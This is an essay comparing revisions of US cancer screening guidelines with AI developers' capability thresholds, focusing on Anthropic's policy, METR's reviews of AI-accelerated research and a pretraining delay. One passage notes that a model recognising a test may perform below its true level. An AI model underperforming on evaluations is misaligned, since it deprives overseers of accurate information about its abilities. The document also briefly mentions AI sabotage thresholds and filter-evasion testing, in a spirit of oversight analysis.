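# Lessons from revised cancer screening guidelines for setting AI capability thresholds

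## What screening guidelines and AI capability thresholds decide

Cancer screening tests people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding cancer while treatment can still change its course. Expert bodies publish guidelines on who should have which test, from what age and how often. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now publish similarly structured rules. These set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must give a model stronger protections or pause work on it.

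Screening guidelines and AI capability thresholds both determine when to act on an early but imperfect sign of trouble. Acting on the sign will harm some people who were never in danger, while waiting for a clearer one will allow some harm that earlier action would have prevented. No rule avoids both losses, so whoever writes it has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), the expert panel that grades preventive care, has made this decision in public for decades. It has changed its advice several times on two cancer tests, the mammogram and the PSA blood test.

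### How a screening test helps and harms

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. The PSA test measures the amount of prostate-specific antigen, a protein, in a man's blood. Cancer can raise the level, but so can an enlarged or inflamed prostate, according to the USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2018). A reading above a chosen cut-off is therefore only a reason to look further, usually with a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue samples with a needle.

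The USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2002) reports that 7 to 13 percent of men, most of whom had never had the test before, had a PSA level above the conventional cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre. Biopsies found cancer in 10 to 30 percent of those above the cut-off. To use round numbers within these ranges, suppose 25 of 1,000 men have a cancer that a pathologist would class as significant. The test flags 20 of them and misses 5. It also flags 80 of the other 975 men. So 100 men go for a biopsy, and 80 of them had a false positive, a result that signals a condition they don't have.

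Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 20 out of 25, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 895 out of 975, or about 92 percent. Both figures are close to the Task Force's 2002 estimates for that cut-off. Even so, four out of five alarms are false, the same proportion as in the USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2012) for cut-offs between 2.5 and 4. This happens because a small error rate among 975 non-cases produces more alarms than a high success rate among 25 true cases. If 250 of the 1,000 men had such a cancer, the same test would flag 200 of them and about 62 others, so roughly three alarms in four would be real. How far to trust a positive result therefore depends on how common the condition is, which sensitivity and specificity do not measure.

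Lowering the PSA cut-off catches more cancers but sends more healthy men for biopsies, and raising it does the reverse. The USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2008) cites an estimate that lowering it from 4 to 2.5 would more than double the number of American men aged 40 to 69 with an abnormal result.

Some of the 20 men whose biopsies found cancer have a tumour growing so slowly that it would never have caused symptoms or death in their lifetime. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. Unlike a false positive, it involves no mistake by the test or the pathologist. The USPSTF's 2012 statement sorted men with screen-detected cancer into those who will die of it despite early treatment, those who would have done well without screening, and those whom early treatment saves. Only men in the last group live longer because of the test, and doctors can't reliably tell which men they are.

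Suppose that 6 of the 20 are overdiagnosed, a share within the range the Task Force gave in 2018. If all six have surgery, they face its full risks, including lasting incontinence for about one man in five, without any benefit. A clear biopsy usually reveals a false positive, but overdiagnosis stays hidden in the individual case. If a man has his prostate removed for a harmless tumour and dies of a stroke at 88, screening will appear to have worked.

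Lead time, the interval by which a test brings a diagnosis forward, can mislead in a similar way. The USPSTF noted in 2002 that it may be four years or more for PSA testing. Screening aims to gain this time because early treatment can work in it, but an earlier diagnosis also lengthens measured survival when the patient lives no longer. A man whose cancer will kill him at 75 regardless of treatment might be diagnosed at 71 from symptoms or at 67 from a PSA test. The test doubles his survival after diagnosis from four years to eight, but he still dies at 75. To learn whether screening works, researchers therefore have to count deaths in screened and unscreened groups.

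The example's assumption that 25 men in 1,000 have significant cancer is questionable. In one study that the USPSTF cited in 2012, doctors took biopsies from men regardless of PSA level and found cancer in nearly 25 percent of them, or about 250 in 1,000, ten times as many. Most of those tumours would presumably never matter, but the 2002 panel observed that clinicians disagree about which ones do, and until they agree, "80 percent sensitivity" has no fixed meaning.

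Mammography has the same harms at different ages, but in different proportions. According to the USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2009), false positives are more common among women in their 40s, while overdiagnosis is the greater concern for older women, because a slow-growing tumour has less time to cause them harm.

### The Task Force and its grades

The Department of Health and Human Services first convened the Task Force in 1984. It has 16 volunteer members, whom the health secretary appoints for four-year terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025). The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives it research and administrative support. A recommendation usually takes one to two years from the choice of topic to publication. Doctors don't have to follow the recommendations, but the Affordable Care Act requires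 most private insurers to cover any service with a grade of A or B at no charge to the patient.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed the panel's chair and vice chair in May 2026 and appointed eight new members in September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). In November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). All the mammography and PSA grades below predate these events.

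Members make two separate judgements about each service. One concerns the size of its net benefit, meaning its benefits minus its harms as ordinary primary care would deliver it. The other concerns certainty, which the USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* describe as the likelihood that the panel's own assessment of the net benefit is correct. The two together fix the letter:

- **A:** high certainty that the net benefit is substantial. Doctors should offer the service.
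- **B:** high certainty that the net benefit is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial. Doctors should offer the service.
- **C:** at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small. Doctors should offer the service to selected patients, according to their circumstances and preferences.
- **D:** moderate or high certainty that there is no net benefit, or that harms outweigh benefits. Doctors should discourage the service.
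- **I:** insufficient evidence to judge the balance at all.

An I means that the Task Force could not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, though it is easy to misread as a mild D. Its grades for screening the oldest patients show the difference. In 2008 it gave PSA testing a D for men of 75 and over. It had no direct trial evidence for that age group, but it could set an upper limit on the benefit because any reduction in deaths takes more than ten years to appear, and a 75-year-old man could expect to live about ten. Mammography still has an I for women of 75 and over. No randomised trial has enrolled them, and the USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024) reports that simulation models suggested a benefit, while an analysis designed to imitate a trial found none for women aged 75 to 84.

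The USPSTF's procedure manual sets rules for assigning letter grades. The task force gives absolute reductions in risk more weight than relative ones, so a test that cuts deaths by the same fraction in two age groups counts for more in the group where the disease is more common. It leaves the financial cost of a service out of the grade. It accepts weaker evidence for harms than for benefits, reasoning that doctors have a special duty not to injure healthy patients. A grade passes only if two thirds of the current members vote for it.

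The table shows what this procedure, and the older version of it in force in 2002, produced for the two tests.

| Test | Year | Ages and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 2002 | 40 and over: B |
| | 2009 | Under 50: C; 50–74: B; 75 and over: I |
| | 2016 | 40–49: C; 50–74: B; 75 and over: I |
| | 2024 | 40–74: B; 75 and over: I |
| PSA test | 2002 | All men without symptoms: I |
| | 2008 | Under 75: I; 75 and over: D |
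| | 2012 | All men: D |
| | 2018 | 55–69: C; 70 and over: D |

The Task Force recommended against routine prostate screening in 1996, then changed the grade to I (insufficient evidence) in 2002 (AHRQ, 2002). Another update to the PSA recommendation is in progress.

The letter grades are not fully comparable across years, because the Task Force has also changed what they mean. The meaning of C has changed the most. According to the USPSTF, it meant no recommendation for or against routine use in 1998, a recommendation against routine use in 2007, and a recommendation to offer the service selectively from 2012. Women in their 40s got a C in both 2009 and 2016, but the first advised against routine screening and the second advised them to choose for themselves.

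The mammography reversals were also smaller than the public argument about them might suggest. In 2009, 2016 and 2024 the panel judged that screening women in their 40s does more good than harm. Its estimate of the net benefit rose from "small" to "moderate", which is the boundary between a C and a B grade, but net benefit itself is continuous. Siu, in *Screening for Breast Cancer*, the Task Force's 2016 statement, argued that the benefit probably rises gradually with age, without a jump at any particular birthday. A guideline still has to name an age, and the USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2002) had already called the exact age at which benefits justify harms "a subjective judgment".

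The revisions should not be surprising. Except for the I statements, every grade in the table since 2009 rests on moderate certainty, which under the panel's definition means that new information could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

### Frontier safety policies, capability thresholds and safeguards

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These are risks that could claim many victims, for example if a model gave a novice working help with a biological weapon or carried out serious cyberattacks with little human guidance. For each danger, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a pause. The threshold is usually described in words, so someone has to decide which test results show that a model has reached it. The result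 they choose is a cut-off in the same sense as 4 nanograms of PSA per millilitre of blood.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, or protection against theft of the model. A filter that stops a would-be poisoner also turns away some toxicologists, and a pause delays whatever good the model would have done. A needless trigger is a safeguard or pause applied to a model that would have caused no severe harm without it. The opposite error occurs when a developer applies neither and the model causes severe harm, possibly to people who have had no dealings with the developer.

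### Where the two decisions match

| Cancer screening | AI capability thresholds | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Test: mammogram or PSA test | Capability test, including uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model | Fairly close |
| Disease: a cancer that will cause symptoms or death | Severe harm that the model would cause or make possible | Loose |
| Treatment: surgery, radiation | Safeguard or pause | Fairly close |
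| False positive | Test result that signals an ability the model lacks | Close |
| Overdiagnosis | Needless trigger on a model that really has the ability | Loose |
| Missed case | Model that stays below the cut-off and then contributes to severe harm | Loose |
| Lead time | Time between the test result and the harm | Loose |

The trouble with the second row is that a dangerous ability causes harm only if somebody misuses it or the model itself acts on it, and if other defences fail. Even when the ability is real, the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds given the models that other developers already offer, may be small. A biopsy can usually settle whether a tumour is physically present, but no comparable follow-up test tells a developer whether its model adds much risk.

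Overdiagnosis is harder to study in AI than in medicine. Doctors cannot identify which patients are overdiagnosed, but researchers can estimate how many there are by comparing thousands of screened people with thousands of unscreened people. An AI developer has only a handful of models and no comparison group without safeguards. If it applies a safeguard and nothing bad happens, it cannot tell from the record whether the safeguard worked or was unnecessary. The term "needless trigger" is also broader than overdiagnosis, because it includes false positives that lead to safeguards.

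Missed cases in AI testing differ from those in cancer screening in both cause and scale. Unlike a PSA reading, a model's score depends on the testers' skill in eliciting its abilities, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its true level. Users can also raise its abilities later by giving it new tools, which shortens the lead time without warning. Because a missed cancer threatens one person while a missed model could threaten a great many, developers may have good reason to accept a higher ratio of false alarms to misses than any screening panel would.

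Two of the Task Force's options have no obvious counterpart in AI capability thresholds. A grade of C leaves a close decision to the patient, which works because the patient both receives the benefit and bears the harm, and so can weigh them. With AI, the developer decides, customers bear the inconvenience of the safeguard, and third parties bear the risk, so the developer can't hand a close decision to anyone else. An I statement, which the Task Force issues when the evidence is insufficient, doesn't help either, because the developer must still either release the model or hold it back.

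The other habit is the lower standard of evidence for harms, and its implications for AI depend on what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is the safeguard, developers should take even weakly supported side effects seriously and be slow to apply it. But it is equally reasonable to treat society as the healthy patient and the new model as the intervention, in which case the same rule supports applying safeguards on weak evidence of danger. The medical analogy doesn't show which reading is right, and people who disagree about AI thresholds are often disagreeing about which one to use.

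## How AI developers set and apply thresholds now

The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe in some detail what a model must be able to do before the company acts. They contain much less about the downsides of acting, and none quantifies them.

### The thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could take the place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in a well-funded team developing a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the organisations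 relying on them and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. None of the four covers cyberattacks, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for them.

Anthropic reworded the higher weapons threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic assessed in August that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new wording. They might have met the old one. Anthropic kept the threshold's label but changed its meaning, as the Task Force did with its C grade.

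OpenAI checks whether its models reach a High or Critical level of dangerous capability, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting newsletter's survey of the field. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table compares the three policies. Its OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns follow the 2025 versions, and later revisions may have changed the details.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
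|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control (exploratory) |
| What crossing requires | The company's planned safeguards; a delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them | A review of the written case for safety before release; tighter security for the model |
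| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and an outside trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Stated cost of acting | The least careful developers may set the pace; no figure | No figure | Slower innovation and narrower access; no figure |

The companies set different thresholds for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold is AI progress accelerating "substantially" from historical rates, with no number given. A company progressing at three times its old pace would pass Anthropic's threshold, fall short of OpenAI's test, and might or might not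 pass Google DeepMind's. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, lists both of Google DeepMind's AI research thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Because the definition has no number, outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

### What the law requires of a threshold

Some of this publishing is now required. Anthropic's (2026) post announcing version 3.0 of its policy lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice among the rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

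SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds for whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines the harm, broadly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, but it lets each developer set the thresholds.

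The EU Code, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is stricter about form. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model in question has not reached. They must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they go ahead. But neither text sets a capability level at which every developer must act, so a developer that sets a high threshold and keeps to it can comply as fully as one that sets a low threshold.

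In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal legislation that would use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and exceed a set level of AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic raises the possibility of adding a capability threshold later, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. That threshold would determine which developers the law covers, not when a covered developer must add a safeguard.

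### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would apply stricter safeguards, and it would not train or deploy the model without them. The commitments did not depend on what other companies were doing. Passing the threshold was also enough to justify the safeguards, so nobody had to weigh their benefits against their drawbacks at that point.

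Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this arrangement. One of the reasons Anthropic gave was that when a model approached a threshold, it could be impossible to tell whether the model had passed it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

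Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In such cases it has applied the safeguards as a precaution, as it did with its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025. This is a defensible way to handle an uncertain test. But the thresholds were also meant to persuade other developers and governments to act, and the company acknowledges that uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous persuades few of them.

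The other main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every frontier developer, so one company's pause may lower it very little. Anthropic argues that such a pause could even raise the risk, if the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace and the more careful company lost its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also doubts that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND that describes the highest of five levels of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

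Anthropic's new policy replaces the old single set of requirements with two columns. The first lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do. The second lists the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The Task Force judges a test under the conditions of ordinary primary care, and Anthropic similarly asks what a pause would achieve in the industry as it exists. The question is fair, but developers can answer it badly, because almost any one of them can argue that its own restraint would change little. A developer making that argument needs evidence about what competitors would do, and Anthropic itself describes the situation it fears as one that "has not yet arisen".

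The policy keeps a firm commitment to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The policy does not promise that Anthropic will stop in a close race where some competitors are careless, the situation it treats as most likely in its reasoning, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

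### Risk Reports and the risk-benefit determination

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must set out the evidence on what the company's models can do, the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk. It must also include a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps to choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk.

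A screening panel would expect a tradeoff analysis to compare the likely benefits and harms of each available option. A developer with a risky new model could release it to everyone, release it with stricter filters, restrict it to vetted users or wait three months. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to compare these options when determining whether the benefits justify the risks. A finding that they do shows that going ahead is better than some unstated alternative, but a slower or more restricted release might be better still.

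According to its contents list, Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, spends about four pages on the benefits of "operating as a frontier AI company", such as informing the world about AI and showing that safety practices are workable. The determination itself and the next two headings all begin on page 91. The listed benefits come from Anthropic's existence, so they don't measure what the public would lose if one model came out a month later or with a tighter filter. Similarly, the achievements of radiology as a field don't show whether the Task Force should recommend screening at 40.

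The second report, published in August 2026, covers February to July and states Anthropic's conclusions as verbal levels. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", while the rating for automated research stayed at "low" with less confidence than before. Anthropic also revised its view of the more ordinary chemical and biological threat after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters, a safeguard that the earlier rating had in effect assumed was fully in place.

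A risk described only as "low" is hard to weigh against a benefit. It could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and for a catastrophe the decision may depend on which. Anthropic's policy requires it to tell readers how it will keep monitoring the risks, but not what result would reverse a determination. Outsiders would find that the most useful thing to know in advance. The determination is therefore better described as a reasoned judgement with named people responsible for it. That is worth having, and many companies offer less, but a tradeoff analysis would also need the alternatives and the quantities.

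Outside review could make up for some of this. Anthropic must obtain it when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that the public can't assess its conclusion. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review at any time, though The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so. The fullest outside check so far concerns a threshold for which Anthropic did have a number.

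### The threshold for AI-accelerated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has rewritten it several times since. The concern is that if AI speeds up AI research, all the other dangers could arrive faster than safeguards can keep up. Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

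The test for dramatic acceleration has three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

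Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly gain instead of doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, it would gain about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

The definition also separates the rate of progress from the productivity of researchers, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C is fixed, doubling L multiplies the rate by 2^0.55, or about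 1.46, and labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate.

In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI sped up research a great deal but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace flat. This is because the company means the threshold to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. Anthropic conceded in the same revision that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

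#### How close the estimate came

Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the danger from automated research as very low. Its models scored so well on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had shared unpublished material with METR. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

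By August Anthropic had a numerical estimate, and it told the public that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also judged it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. Brinsa's paper and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) both report that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

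Both "less than two" and "roughly two" accurately describe 1.97, but the first suggests that the threshold has not been reached, while the second suggests that nobody can tell whether it has. No available measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, just as a PSA reading of 3.9 is little more reassuring than one of 4.0.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

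On the same day, METR published a wider study of Anthropic's pace of progress by October. According to Brinsa, most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was a composite score of many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

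The answer also depended on which models went into the calculation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Only the company could therefore make the measurements that mattered most. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

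#### Whether AI caused the speedup

A doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that were true of all research labour, the formula above would imply that progress had nearly quadrupled, even with no extra computing power. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the gap between the reported twelvefold speedup and a doubling supports its caution.

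Tadepalli thinks 80 percent is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the gain comes from that purchase. Subtracting that part brings AI's share below half. This is a serious objection to METR's figure but a weaker one to the threshold, since a share of 40 percent could still count as "substantial". The extra computing power also may not be a separate cause if Anthropic bought it because of the AI.

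nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, offers an explanation that would do more damage. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, around the time when developers began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-off boost later. If so, the doubling is real but automation had little to do with it, and there is less reason to expect further acceleration. METR's finding that non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025 fits this account fairly well. Its view that AI had become the main factor by October 2026 does not, but that view rests partly on evidence outsiders can't see.

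Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

#### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus, which show how its view changed. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

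In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because this one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's trajectory. The policy permits this because Anthropic need only "expect" a doubling. Zinner defends the provision by arguing that the work behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark trend shows it.

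That is a good argument for acting on a forecast, and it also justifies screening people without symptoms. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that METR could not discuss some material, including forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Anthropic's policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold, and the commitments to delay and the strictest rule on outside review both depend on that term. It is unclear whether those provisions apply when the company meets the threshold through its expected pace but finds that its newest model does not cross it. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

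The policy clearly calls for several measures at this point, none of which is a pause. Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security and to keep complete logs of its critical AI development, using AI to search them for threats. It also plans systematic checks of its models' behaviour and progress reports open to outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company completed one item on 6 October, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, designed to match or beat the outside participants in its bug bounty programme.

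#### The delay announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, though no incident had prompted the decision. The time would go mainly to improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it.

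The delay came less than three weeks after the determination, which suggests that the determination led to it, but Amodei does not give that as the reason, and the paragraph announcing the delay does not mention the threshold. He had also been arguing for a slower pace since September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up. The same concern about accelerating research may well have motivated both decisions. But according to the public record, Anthropic met a threshold that did not require a pause, then paused under a standard it had not published as a threshold.

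Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Outsiders also have trouble confirming how much of a pause it is. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might merely have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the same computers for later stages of their training.

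Along with the delay, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Of the three measures, this experimental wait relates most directly to the danger described in the AI research threshold. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

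## Measuring the benefit with outcome trials

A pause or a misuse filter, like a mammogram or a PSA test, is worthwhile only if it prevents some harm. To find out whether a cancer test does any good, researchers run trials in which they randomly choose who is offered screening, then count deaths in both groups for years. Three large PSA trials have included more than 650,000 men, and researchers followed some of them for 23 years. Screening bodies accept the wait because quicker measures can show a large benefit where there is none.

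### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

Hospitals often report survival as the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, and lead time can greatly raise that figure. The man in the earlier example dies at 75 either way, but he counts as a five-year survivor if doctors diagnose him at 67 and not if they diagnose him at 71. A clinic that treated only men like him could raise its five-year survival rate from zero to 100 percent by introducing the test, even though none of them would live longer.

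Slow-growing tumours also distort survival statistics, an effect called length bias. Suppose half of all tumours grow fast and are detectable for one year before they cause symptoms, while the other half grow slowly and are detectable for four years. A test every four years will find all the slow tumours but only a quarter of the fast ones, so 80 percent of the cancers it finds will be slow. Patients whose cancers are found by the test will outlive other patients on average, mostly because their tumours were milder.

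Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, since it adds patients who were never going to die of their cancer. If 60 of 100 men with symptoms live five years, and screening finds harmless tumours in another 50 men who all live that long, the five-year survival rate rises from 60 percent to 73 percent (110 of 150), even though nobody has lived any longer.

Randomised trials deal with all three distortions. Researchers measure time from when a man joins the trial, and they count the deaths in his whole group, including men who refuse the test and men who are never diagnosed. The USPSTF held in 2012 that only randomised trials can accurately show how many men early treatment saves.

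Trial researchers count deaths from the cancer itself, although counting deaths from any cause would be cleaner because nobody would have to judge what killed an old man with several illnesses. Screening can change total deaths too little for a trial to detect reliably. Of the 17,256 deaths in the main age group of the European PSA trial by 2012, only 462 were from prostate cancer. Preventing a fifth of those would lower total deaths by about half a percent, and the trial could not reliably detect a change of less than about two percent. The Task Force thought it important that total deaths had not fallen, but total deaths would have looked much the same even if screening worked.

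### The European trial over 23 years

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993 and ran in eight countries. Its main analysis covers about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69. Researchers invited one group for a PSA test, usually every four years, but not the other. At most centres, a reading of 3 nanograms per millilitre or more led to a biopsy.

*Screening and prostate-cancer mortality in a randomized European study* reported the first results in 2009, after a median follow-up of nine years. The death rate from prostate cancer was 20 percent lower in the screening group. Few men had died of it by then, so the difference was only 0.71 deaths per 1,000 men, or one death prevented for every 1,410 men invited. Roobol, de Vos and Mansson (2025) published the final analysis in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*.

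| Median follow-up | Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | Men invited per death prevented | Extra men diagnosed per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 20% | 1,410 | 48 |
| 16 years | 20% | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 13% | 456 | 12 |

Between nine and 23 years of follow-up, the relative reduction in prostate cancer deaths fell from 20 percent to 13 percent, but the absolute reduction tripled. The median age of death from prostate cancer is 80, so these deaths became more common as the men aged, and a smaller percentage reduction prevented more of them. By 23 years, 1.4 percent of the screening group and 1.6 percent of the control group had died of the disease, according to NEJM Clinician. The screening group had 70 percent more diagnoses than the control group at nine years, but this excess fell to 30 percent by 23 years as the control group partly caught up.

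Soon after the first report, Hanley (2010) warned that a single average over the whole follow-up would mislead, because the benefit of screening appears only after several years. Including the early years, when screening can't yet have saved anyone, makes it look less effective than it is.

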